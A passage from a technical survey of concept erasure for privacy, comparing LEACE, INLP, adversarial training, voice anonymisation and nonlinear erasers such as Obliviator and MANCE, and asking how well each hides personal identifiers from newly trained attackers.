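h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

For Ann and Ben, δ = (2, 0), μ = (0, 0) and Σ⁻¹ = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. The numerator is x₁ − x₂ and the denominator is 2, so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), leaving (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 3 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Mean projection replaces x₁ with 0, which gives a mean squared change of 3. LEACE changes the activations less because it replaces x₁ with the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, and x₂ doesn't reveal the author.

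| Edit of (x₁, x₂) | Result | Averages for Ann and Ben | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | both (0, 0) | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 3 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 2 |

An attacker learns the same thing from (0, x₂) as from (x₂, x₂), since anyone can compute one from the other. LEACE therefore hides no more than mean projection does. Its advantage is that it keeps activations closer to the originals, which the network's later layers were trained on. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, because whitening then changes nothing.

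On real activations, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. The *LEACE* experiments included removing 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In another test on BERT, with short biographies, LEACE removed one dimension and reduced linear prediction of gender to chance. The accuracy of predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

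The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting a protected attribute only from 88.0% to 84.5%.

### Edits that an attacker can undo

Steering fails this standard completely, because it preserves every difference between activations. If a developer subtracts cv from each activation, an attacker with a probe w·h + b can recover the original scores by changing the bias to b + c(w·v).

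Shrinking the component along v without reducing it to zero doesn't hide the identifier from a retrained linear probe. If the developer cuts the component to a tenth of its size, the attacker can multiply the probe's weight along v by ten. A retrained probe can compensate in the same way for any edit that multiplies activations by an invertible matrix. A linear edit can hide information from the probe only if it sends different activations to the same point.

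Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, measured this for conceptors. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to the activations of texts that show some trait, and its complement shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. The complement multiplies the component along a direction with variance λ by 1/(1 + α²λ), where α sets the strength of the edit. This factor can be small but is never zero, so the edit is invertible.

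They used three language models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour. For each combination of model and trait, they had 200 activations, half from texts written under an instruction to show the trait and half from texts written under an instruction to do the opposite. They fitted each edit on 120 activations, trained a new linear probe on 40 others and tested it on the last 40, rotating the groups five times. The table gives averages over all combinations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The size of an edit is its mean squared change as a share of the activations' variance.

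| Edit | Dimensions removed | Balanced accuracy of new probe | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 0 |
| Conceptor complement | 0 | 89.3% | 0.001 |
| Random projection | 1 | 89.3% | 0.021 |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 82.9% | 0.079 |
| LEACE | 1 | 66.3% | 0.079 |
| Random projection | 20 | 89.1% | 0.439 |
| INLP, 20 rounds | 20 | 66.9% | 0.551 |

LEACE and one round of INLP changed the activations by the same amount, but LEACE hid far more of the identifier. INLP needed 20 rounds and an edit about seven times as large to reach a similar classifier accuracy.

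The conceptor result fits the algebra but is a weak test of it, because the edit hardly changed the activations at the strength used. The probe would probably have done just as well if the edit had not been invertible. The algebra also assumes an attacker with enough data and precision. Razdan and Balamurugan point out that a probe fitted to limited data, with a penalty on large weights, may not fully compensate for an edit that it could undo in principle.

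### The guarantee covers only the data used for fitting

The new probes in that study scored 66.3%, but they should have scored 50% if LEACE makes linear prediction impossible. The proof concerns the true class means, which a developer has to estimate from examples. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes, the guarantee then holds for those examples and not automatically for others. In that study, LEACE equalised the class means of 120 activations, each with between 1,536 and 4,096 entries. With so few examples and so many entries, the estimates are bound to be inaccurate, and some of the true difference survives.

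Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also used separate data to fit the edit, train the probe and test the probe. They point out that earlier studies often fitted the edit and trained the probe on the same data, where LEACE is certain to succeed. Even with separate data, LEACE hid gender and profession almost completely from new probes on BERT activations from several hundred thousand biographies. Removing the subspace given by a probe's weights left much of both.

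The results were worse for voices. On unseen data, LEACE left some information about the speaker in the activations of HuBERT, a speech model. Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways to find a subspace that holds speaker identity, and none of the subspaces captured it well for speakers outside the fitting data. This matters for any service that removes speaker identity from recordings, because most of its users will be new speakers.

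An edit can also become outdated. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), a study of compressing data for transmission, considers a network that keeps training after a developer has fitted LEACE and frozen it. Training can move the private information into directions that the frozen edit does not remove, so the study refitted LEACE every five passes through the training data.

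### A low gain in loss can hide high accuracy

Linear guardedness limits how much a classifier can reduce its expected loss. People usually care about how often an attacker guesses right, which is a different quantity.

Suppose that after an edit, nine in ten of Ann's texts have a component of 1 along some direction and the rest have −9. For Ben, nine in ten have −1 and the rest have 9. Both averages are zero, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss. Yet an attacker who answers "Ann" for positive values and "Ben" for negative ones is right 90% of the time. A confident linear predictor would have a large loss on the few extreme values, but each of them counts as only one mistake when measuring accuracy.

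Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed this weakness in mean projection, which arises because a few outliers can pull a class mean far from most of its members. They proposed an alternative that uses a kind of multidimensional median and guarantees that any linear classifier makes at least a certain number of errors, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions. In their experiments, mean projection worked well despite this weakness.

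*Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other. In the example, a randomly chosen text by Ann has a higher value than a randomly chosen text by Ben 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score. A developer who relies on LEACE should therefore also measure the accuracy and AUROC of new probes.

### Many people, many dimensions

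Hiding whether a text contains an email address means removing one dimension, because there are two classes and so one difference in means. Hiding whose address it is can mean removing far more. With k people there are k class means, and a linear eraser has to remove every dimension spanned by the differences between them, which can be up to k − 1.

If 2,305 people have mean activations in Gemma2-2b whose differences span all 2,304 dimensions, the only edit of this kind that hides them all from linear classifiers maps every activation to the same point. An edit can preserve more if the means lie in a smaller subspace. But means estimated from a few examples per person contain random errors, which tend to spread them across extra dimensions. In the extreme case where each person appears once in the fitting data, each activation is its own class mean, so making the means equal makes all the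 activations identical.

A developer can remove fewer dimensions by protecting fewer people. Hiding 20 named people among everyone else involves 21 classes and requires removing at most 20 dimensions, but an attacker can still tell the other people apart.

In small groups, erasure can prevent linear probes from identifying people. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, applied LEACE to three models of electrical brain recordings, using four datasets of 17 to 65 people. Identity was one of the strongest patterns in the activations. After the edit, a linear probe for identity performed at chance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, although a nonlinear probe could still recover some identity information in one of the models.

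Two of the datasets included recordings of each person in two conditions, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic. Erasing identity improved prediction of the condition by 6 to 12 percentage points, because differences between people had been obscuring the differences between conditions. But erasing identity also hides any label that never changes for a given person, such as a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, from linear classifiers. If every person has the same mean activation, patients and healthy people have the same mean too.

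### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Even when an edit guards a label perfectly, a linear classifier with several outputs may recover the label. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) with an example like this one. Ann's activations form two equal clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Ben's form two around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the author.

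A linear classifier with four outputs can have the scores x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. A different score is highest for each cluster, so the classifier's choice identifies the cluster, and a lookup table then gives the author. Each score has the same average for Ann and Ben, but the classifier's choice can still distinguish them because picking the highest score is not a linear step.

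The theorem covers any data in which straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one label. If the classifier has enough outputs, its choice can then reveal the label almost perfectly. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the answer of a classifier with two outputs reveals no more than the small amount that the edit left available to linear predictors.

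They tested both results on BERT activations of biographies, after an edit that kept the accuracy of linear gender prediction within two percentage points of always guessing the more common gender. They then trained a classifier with 4 to 8 outputs specifically to recover gender, and it did so completely. An attacker could build such a classifier, but an ordinary one trained for another task may reveal much less. When they trained classifiers to choose between two professions, the answers revealed little about gender.

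The biography experiment in *LEACE* suggests that ordinary training can undo some of the benefit of erasure. The researchers compared how often a classifier picked the right profession out of 28 for men and for women. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after they erased gender, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations. The classifier's multiple outputs may not be the only cause. Even if men and women have equal mean activations over all biographies, their means can still differ among nurses alone. Some versions of LEACE are fitted separately within each group to address this.

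The theorem is relevant to language models, whose last layer is a linear map that scores tens of thousands of tokens. Erasing a concept just before this map gives the scores the same average for every class, but the token the model then chooses can still depend on the concept. Earlier researchers had assumed that, because the map is linear, this erasure would keep the concept out of the output.

### Erasing at every layer

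Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, applies LEACE at every layer to remove the copies that an edit at a single layer misses. The developer has to fit the edits in order, first fitting LEACE to the input of the first layer and applying it, then running the edited activations through that layer and fitting the next edit to the output. Edits fitted separately to the original model may fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

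INLP removes so many dimensions that using it at several layers makes a transformer produce gibberish. LEACE's projection isn't orthogonal, so it can lengthen some activations, and in some models they grew until the computation broke down. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal eraser solved this problem and kept the guarantee, because any weighted average of two matrices that send the differences in means to zero also sends them to zero.

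The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, fitting the edits on about 4 million tokens and testing on another 4 million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte for four of the models, where lower is better. The random edit removed the same number of dimensions at each layer as the scrubbing did. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

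| Model | No edit | Random edit | Scrubbing with LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The random edits did little harm, so the damage came from the specific directions that LEACE removed. LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss to two and a half times its original value and made both Pythia models predict text worse than token frequencies alone would. An orthogonal eraser did even more damage in every model, raising LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24.

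These figures probably overstate how much scrubbing an identifier type such as "email address" would worsen a model's predictions. Part of speech affects almost every word a model predicts, while email addresses are rare, and hiding one identifier type takes one dimension per layer instead of the 17 for part of speech. The experiment included no identifiers, and the *LEACE* paper calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

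## The view that removal must hold against every newly trained attacker

Suppose that along one coordinate, Ann's activations are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, while everyone else's are 0. Ann's average is 0, the same as everyone else's, so the activations are linearly guarded and LEACE would not change this coordinate. But squaring it gives 1 for Ann and 0 for anyone else, which identifies her every time. Even a simple threshold does fairly well. If half of the activations are Ann's, answering "Ann" whenever the value is above 0.5 is right 75% of the time, because it identifies half of her activations and never mislabels anyone else's.

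The network's later layers can have much the same effect as squaring. In many networks, an MLP neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If one such neuron receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to the absolute value of x, which is 1 for Ann and 0 for everyone else. A linear probe could then find Ann again one layer after the edit.

Some researchers therefore require statistical independence. The edited activation h′ must have the same distribution whatever the identifier z is:

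P(h′ | z) = P(h′) for every value of z

If this holds, no classifier of any kind can predict z from h′ better than a constant guess, and neither can anything that a later layer computes from h′ alone. For two equally common classes, the accuracy of the best possible attacker is

1/2 + (1/2) × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes assign to any set of activations. In Ann's case it is 1, so the best attacker is always right.

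The standard suits systems that share activations, because anyone who receives the activations can train any classifier on them. To test whether an edit meets the standard, researchers freeze the edit, train a few new attackers on the edited activations, and report how well the attackers recover the personal information.

### Why the adversary from training is a poor test

One way to hide a private property is to train the network against an attacker. An encoder turns a text into an activation, one classifier uses the activation for the main task, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the private property from it. The adversary learns as usual, but the training procedure reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the encoder, so each update changes the encoder to make the adversary less accurate. Once the adversary's accuracy has dropped to chance, the information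 appears to be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a new attacker can predict a hidden attribute better than chance even when the adversary used in training cannot. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary was used to hide the writer's race, with race labels inferred from location and word choice. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. On the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% at the end of training. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same data, which scored 56.0%. On the mention task, the new attacker scored 63.1%.

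Without any adversary, attackers had scored 64.5% and 71.5%, so adversarial training did remove some of the information. But the adversary was trained only against an encoder that kept changing to defeat it, while the new attacker was trained on a fixed one. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for the sentiment task did even better, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once. These reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it.

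Even an accuracy of 56% can expose personal information when an attacker has many activations from the same person. With 101 tweets by one author, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time if the errors on different tweets were independent. In practice, the errors are partly correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

### Testing on speakers the network has never heard

Speech researchers have done the most to test whether an actual identifier, the voice, has been removed. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied a speech recogniser in which an encoder on the user's device turns speech into activations and a server turns the activations into text. They trained the encoder against an adversary whose task was to identify the speaker from among 251 people.

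They measured privacy in two ways. First, they froze the encoder, trained the adversary some more, and measured its accuracy on new recordings of the same 251 people. Second, they trained a new system for speaker verification, which means deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person, and tested it on 29 people who were not in the training data.

The usual measure for speaker verification is the equal error rate. The system scores each pair of recordings and accepts the pair as the same speaker if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more true matches but accepts fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches rejected equals the share of false matches accepted. It is 0% for a perfect attacker and 50% for one no better than chance, so a higher rate means more privacy.

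| What the attacker receives | Accuracy on 251 known speakers | Equal error rate on new speakers | Word error rate of the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features of the recording | 93.1% | 5.72% | not applicable |
| Activations, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Activations, weaker adversarial training | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Activations, stronger adversarial training | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

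When tested on speakers from the training data, the stronger adversarial training appeared to remove nearly all of the identity information, but it made new speakers slightly easier to recognise. Testing only on the training speakers would therefore have made the method look effective. Most of the privacy for new speakers came from ordinary speech recognition training, before any adversary was involved. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been trained on too few speakers, or that training it to identify known speakers doesn't teach an encoder to defeat speaker verification.

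### What the attacker knows about the edit

The result of a test also depends on what the attacker knows. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, examined this for voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another person. This technique edits audio instead of activations, but the same question arises for both. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker didn't know about the conversion, so the protection might have depended entirely on secrecy.

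In their scenario, the attacker has some natural speech from a person and wants to find that person's recordings in a database of converted speech. They defined three attackers:

- An **ignorant** attacker doesn't know about the conversion and trains a recognition system on ordinary speech.
- A **semi-informed** attacker knows the conversion method and the rule for choosing targets, but not the actual choices. This attacker converts other speech in the same way, with random targets, and trains on the result.
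- An **informed** attacker also knows which target each user chose.

The table gives equal error rates for a conversion method based on a neural network. On unconverted speech the rate was 4.31%.

| Attacker | One target for everyone | One target per user | New target for every recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 27.68% | 32.20% | 30.59% |
| Semi-informed | 13.64% | 43.03% | 5.42% |
| Informed | 4.71% | 0.20% | 5.52% |

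All three rules seem to give reasonable protection against an ignorant attacker, but none does against an informed one. Even choosing a new target for every recording, which sounds like the safest rule, leaves the speaker easy to identify, because an attacker who trains on randomly converted speech learns to use whatever survives the conversion. That rule also garbled the speech so badly that a recogniser trained on converted recordings had a word error rate of 115.1% (the rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words).

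When each user had one target voice, the informed attacker did better than on unconverted speech, probably because the target voice then identified the user. The same rule gave the highest error for the semi-informed attacker, at 43.03%, but this figure overstates the protection. A semi-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and act like an ignorant one, whose error was 32.20%. The semi-informed attack was therefore not the best possible, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best attacker of a given type is hard.

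The attacker's recognition technique also mattered. Against VoiceMask, another conversion method, an ignorant attacker had an error of 50.55% with an older technique, which is no better than guessing, and 28.69% with a newer one.

For an activation edit, the equivalent of the semi-informed attacker knows how the edit works, applies it to their own labelled activations and trains a model on the result. Assuming a weaker attacker would be unwise when the edit runs on users' devices or its code is public, because anyone can then study it.

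### Competing to break voice anonymisation

One way to find better attackers is to invite other people to build them. The VoicePrivacy initiative, which began in 2020, runs public challenges in voice anonymisation and defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it. Teams built anonymisation systems in the first three challenges, then tried to break seven of these systems in the next one, described in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025).

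The participants were semi-informed attackers. They received original and anonymised training speech, a description of each anonymisation system and, where available, its software. They had to beat the attacker from the 2024 challenge, a standard speaker recognition network trained on anonymised speech. That attacker did not use the strongest available networks or clues such as similarities in what people said.

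Eleven teams submitted results. For each anonymisation system, the best attack lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. The most successful team won on six of the seven systems by adapting a speaker recognition network already trained on other speech. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the 2024 evaluation overestimated the protection, even though it used newly trained, semi-informed attackers.

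The best anonymisation systems still had error rates above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. The test set contained 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers. At an error rate of 25%, an attacker would accept about 750 of the same-speaker pairs and 5,160 of the different-speaker pairs as matches. About one in eight accepted pairs would be correct, compared with one in 22 for pairs picked at random, so the attacker could narrow a search but would be far from identifying people reliably.

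### Measuring dependence without choosing a classifier

Another approach is to measure the dependence between activations and identifiers directly. The methods for this use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two activations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which in one dimension can be written as

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²)

The maximum mean discrepancy compares similarities within each class to similarities between classes. If a and a′ are random activations from one class and b and b′ are random activations from the other, its square is

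average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b)

Two randomly chosen activations of Ann's are equal half the time, with similarity 1, and differ by 2 the other half, with similarity 0.018, so their average similarity is 0.509. Other people's activations are all equal, so their average similarity is 1. Ann's activations always differ from theirs by 1, with similarity 0.368. The total is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773, so the measure detects the difference. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, all three averages would be 0, because that kernel compares only the means. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

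The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, extends this to identifiers with any number of values. It adds up squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the identifier. Researchers estimate it from n examples as

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) × trace(K C L C)

where K contains the similarities between activations, L contains the similarities between identifiers, and C is a matrix that subtracts averages. For an identifier with two values, HSIC is the squared discrepancy times a constant. With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, its true value is zero exactly when the activation and the identifier are independent.

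A small HSIC value is weaker evidence of removal than a value of zero. Dividing every activation by a million removes no information, but it brings HSIC close to zero because the kernel then gives nearly the same value for every pair of activations. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore have to rescale the activations first.

### How well nonlinear erasers work

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that minimises HSIC in repeated rounds. In each round, a small network transforms the activations to reduce their dependence on the private property while preserving their dependence on the original activations. A second step then selects functions of the result that carry useful information and have no covariance with the property. If labels for a permitted task are available, both steps can use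 them to preserve information useful for that task.

Akbari and colleagues attacked the result with MLPs and with support vector machines that can draw curved boundaries. They trained ten attackers and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. After *Obliviator*, the attackers predicted gender in biographies and race in tweets at about chance. After the best earlier method, accuracy was still 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers had fine-tuned the language model for the task.

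*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* proposes LEOPARD, a projection that learns which dimensions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between classes. A version that applies a form of LEACE first keeps LEACE's guarantee against linear predictors, because no later projection can make equal class means differ. It has no such guarantee against nonlinear attackers. LEOPARD also has to discard far more dimensions than LEACE. It kept 150 of 768 dimensions to bring gender prediction from BERT activations down to 55.9%, whereas LEACE removes only one.

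Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation x into a code and then reconstructs x from the code. Their decoder also receives the private property c, so the code z doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets how much weight to put on erasure. The paper includes a proof that reconstruction is the right way to preserve information. Write I for mutual information and H for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. If z is a function of x and is independent of c, then

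I(x; z) = I(x; z | c) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the code. The second is zero if the decoder can reconstruct x perfectly from z and c, and in that case no other code independent of c retains more information about x. However, the theorem assumes that the code is independent of c and doesn't show that training produces an eraser with such a code. The claim that the code keeps everything other than c also assumes that the rest of the activation's content is independent of c.

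The table compares these erasers on BERT activations of biographies. The figures for *Obliviator* come from tests by Simai and colleagues.

| Eraser | Accuracy of predicting gender | Accuracy of predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | about 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| *Obliviator* without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
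| *Obliviator* with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common label | about 54% | 30% to 34% |

The autoencoder lost about 6 points of profession accuracy, while the others lost 15 or more. The comparison with LEOPARD is loose because LEOPARD's evaluation averaged the attackers' accuracy over five runs, while the evaluations of the other two methods used the strongest attacker's accuracy. Simai and colleagues also trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best balance of privacy and usefulness, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

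These accuracies concern activations that someone shares or stores. An eraser inside a running language model must return activations that later layers can use, and *Obliviator* may return vectors with a different number of entries. The autoencoder's decoder restores the original number, but small reconstruction errors accumulate as the model generates text. To steer Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text, Simai and colleagues compressed its final activations to a code of 512 numbers and reconstructed them at every step. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and reconstructing the activations without steering did similar damage. With a code of 2,048 numbers, perplexity was 10.9.

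*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) avoids this problem by moving activations in small steps without changing their length. It trains an MLP to predict the private property and finds the direction each activation would have to move to change the prediction. It then keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby, unedited activations also vary, so that the result still resembles a normal activation. It repeats these steps, training a new MLP every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and projects out up to two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. That first stage alone would hide Ann, whose activations vary along a coordinate where everyone else's are constant.

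The experiments covered 13 language models with three properties each, such as gender and sycophancy, giving 39 settings. The attackers were newly trained MLPs, and each eraser could lose only a limited amount of accuracy on a permitted task. The table shows how many percentage points the attackers' accuracy remained above that of always guessing the most common label. Brackets show the number of settings in which the eraser stayed within the limit.

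| Eraser | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points | Loss of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| *Obliviator* | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

MANCE++ looks like the best of these methods, but the evaluation favours it in two ways. The eraser produces a series of edited activations, and Avitan and colleagues reported the one that leaked least on the test data, instead of choosing it on separate data. The attackers were also MLPs, the same type of classifier that MANCE trains to find its steps. The comparison with *Obliviator* is uncertain too, because *Obliviator* stayed within the strictest limit in only 13 of the 39 settings in another of the paper's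 tables. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under one testing procedure, not as guarantees.

The tests of these four erasers on real data covered only properties with two or three values, such as gender. Hiding which of thousands of people an activation belongs to is harder to achieve and to check, because every person's activations must have the same whole distribution, not just the same mean.

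### Can failed attacks show independence?

The main objection to this standard is that nobody can confirm that an eraser meets it, because each attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage.

Akbari and colleagues trained a single, deeper network to minimise HSIC, without *Obliviator*'s repeated rounds. New MLP attackers performed at chance, which would have passed as complete erasure in most studies, but a support vector machine trained on the same activations reached about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and trained the MLPs again, they did about as well as the support vector machine. The original activations had still contained the information, in a form that was hard for an MLP to learn from.

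Simai and colleagues demonstrated the same point with an invertible edit, which cannot remove information. Their steering method changes the mean and covariance of a model's activations to make its text less toxic. New attackers trained on the edited activations predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the original activations. When the researchers reversed the edit before training the attackers, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so nearly all of the apparent erasure came from the attackers' limits. A test should therefore include an attacker that reverses the edit first.

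Using several types of attacker helps, because a developer can't safely assume that any one type is the strongest. On one dataset of tweets, where chance was 50.1%, an MLP predicted race from the autoencoder's codes with 52.9% accuracy, but a method that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3%. On the biographies, the same two methods differed by only about a percentage point.

Defenders of the view have two replies. The first is to test for independence statistically instead of relying on classifiers. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out activations, then shuffled the labels 500 times and computed it again each time. If the activations and labels are independent, the real value should look like the shuffled ones, and a test at the 5% level should reject independence in about one sample out of 20. For the autoencoder's codes on the two tweet datasets, this was the number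 of rejections in 20 samples:

| Dataset | 1,000 activations per sample | 2,000 activations | 5,000 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of other users | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

For the original BERT activations, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples at every size. The autoencoder therefore removed most but not all of the dependence. A developer who had tested only 1,000 activations would have found no sign of a problem. The test can show that an eraser has failed, but if it doesn't reject independence, the sample may just have been too small. Theory can't yet confirm success for erasers that also preserve useful information. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

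The second reply is that security claims usually rest on surviving determined attacks by people who know the design, rather than on defeating every conceivable attack. On this view, independence is the goal, and the strongest known attack provisionally measures how far an eraser is from reaching it. VoicePrivacy evaluates protection this way, and its attacker challenge changed the measured protection considerably. The evidence for the four activation erasers is weaker because the researchers who proposed each method also chose the attackers used to test it.

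## The view that personal data must be deleted from the weights or the training data

An edit to the activations could defeat every attacker who sees them and still leave the model's weights unchanged. If the model memorised Ann's phone number during training, the weights still hold it, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the edit.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to unlearning methods that change only the prompt or the choice of tokens. They divide a language model into three parts: a step that prepares the prompt, the network, and a rule for choosing each token from the network's scores. Because these methods leave the network unchanged, Hu and colleagues conclude that they don't truly remove the information. An activation edit acts inside the network, but it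 also leaves the weights unchanged.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) argued in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* that information should be deleted directly from the weights. If a fact is missing from the weights, no prompt can extract it, and people who download the model can't find it. They treated removal from activations as a different problem because it acts on one input at a time. Removing the data before training offers similar protection.

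An identifier can get past the edit even while it is running, so the case for this view doesn't depend only on the risk that someone switches the edit off.

### Ways around an edit at one layer

Suppose a prompt contains Ann's phone number and a developer projects out a phone-number direction at layer 9. Later layers can't reconstruct what the projection deleted if they receive only the edited activation, but they usually receive information from other sources too.

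The other tokens are one source of information about the number, because each word after it passes through eight layers before the edit, and attention in those layers can read the unedited number. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped the words around an entity from attending to it, while the position that writes the answer could still attend to both. With some prompt templates, late layers then attended much less to the entity. The surrounding words needed only one or two layers of attention to store the information that successful copying depended on, and an edit at layer 9 comes well after that.

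Editing only some of the tokens leaves more activations from which the model can recover the information. *PrivacyScalpel* changed only the newest token's activations at each step, so attention in every later layer could still draw on the unedited activations of the prompt. Tests that check only some of the tokens can also miss information. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token detected a suppressed concept mainly in the early layers, but probes on the average over all tokens detected it in nearly every layer. A developer who checked only the last token could wrongly conclude that the later layers no longer held the concept.

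The network may also hold the same information in more than one feature. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In three, two neurons in different layers both contributed to the judgment, and when the researchers disturbed one, the other carried part of the signal. Even after they set both neurons to the values that the opposite verdict would produce, 43% to 46% of the model's total effect on the verdict remained. An email address could activate separate features for the @ sign, the company and the surname, so zeroing one would leave the others.

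Later layers can also offset the effect of an ablation on the output, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the main neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They found that the contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 normally contributes −1.5, which counts against the model's verdict. Removing the signal changes its contribution to 0.5, so the component seems to compensate for the removal, although its rule has not changed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one, with a negative slope.

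This compensation can weaken a privacy edit, although it does not restore deleted information. If a developer ablates a feature that promotes Ann's number, the counterweights to that feature oppose the number less, so any remaining copies of it have more influence on the output. The evidence comes from true-or-false judgements, and the effect sizes may differ for personal data. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in a vision model, which depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

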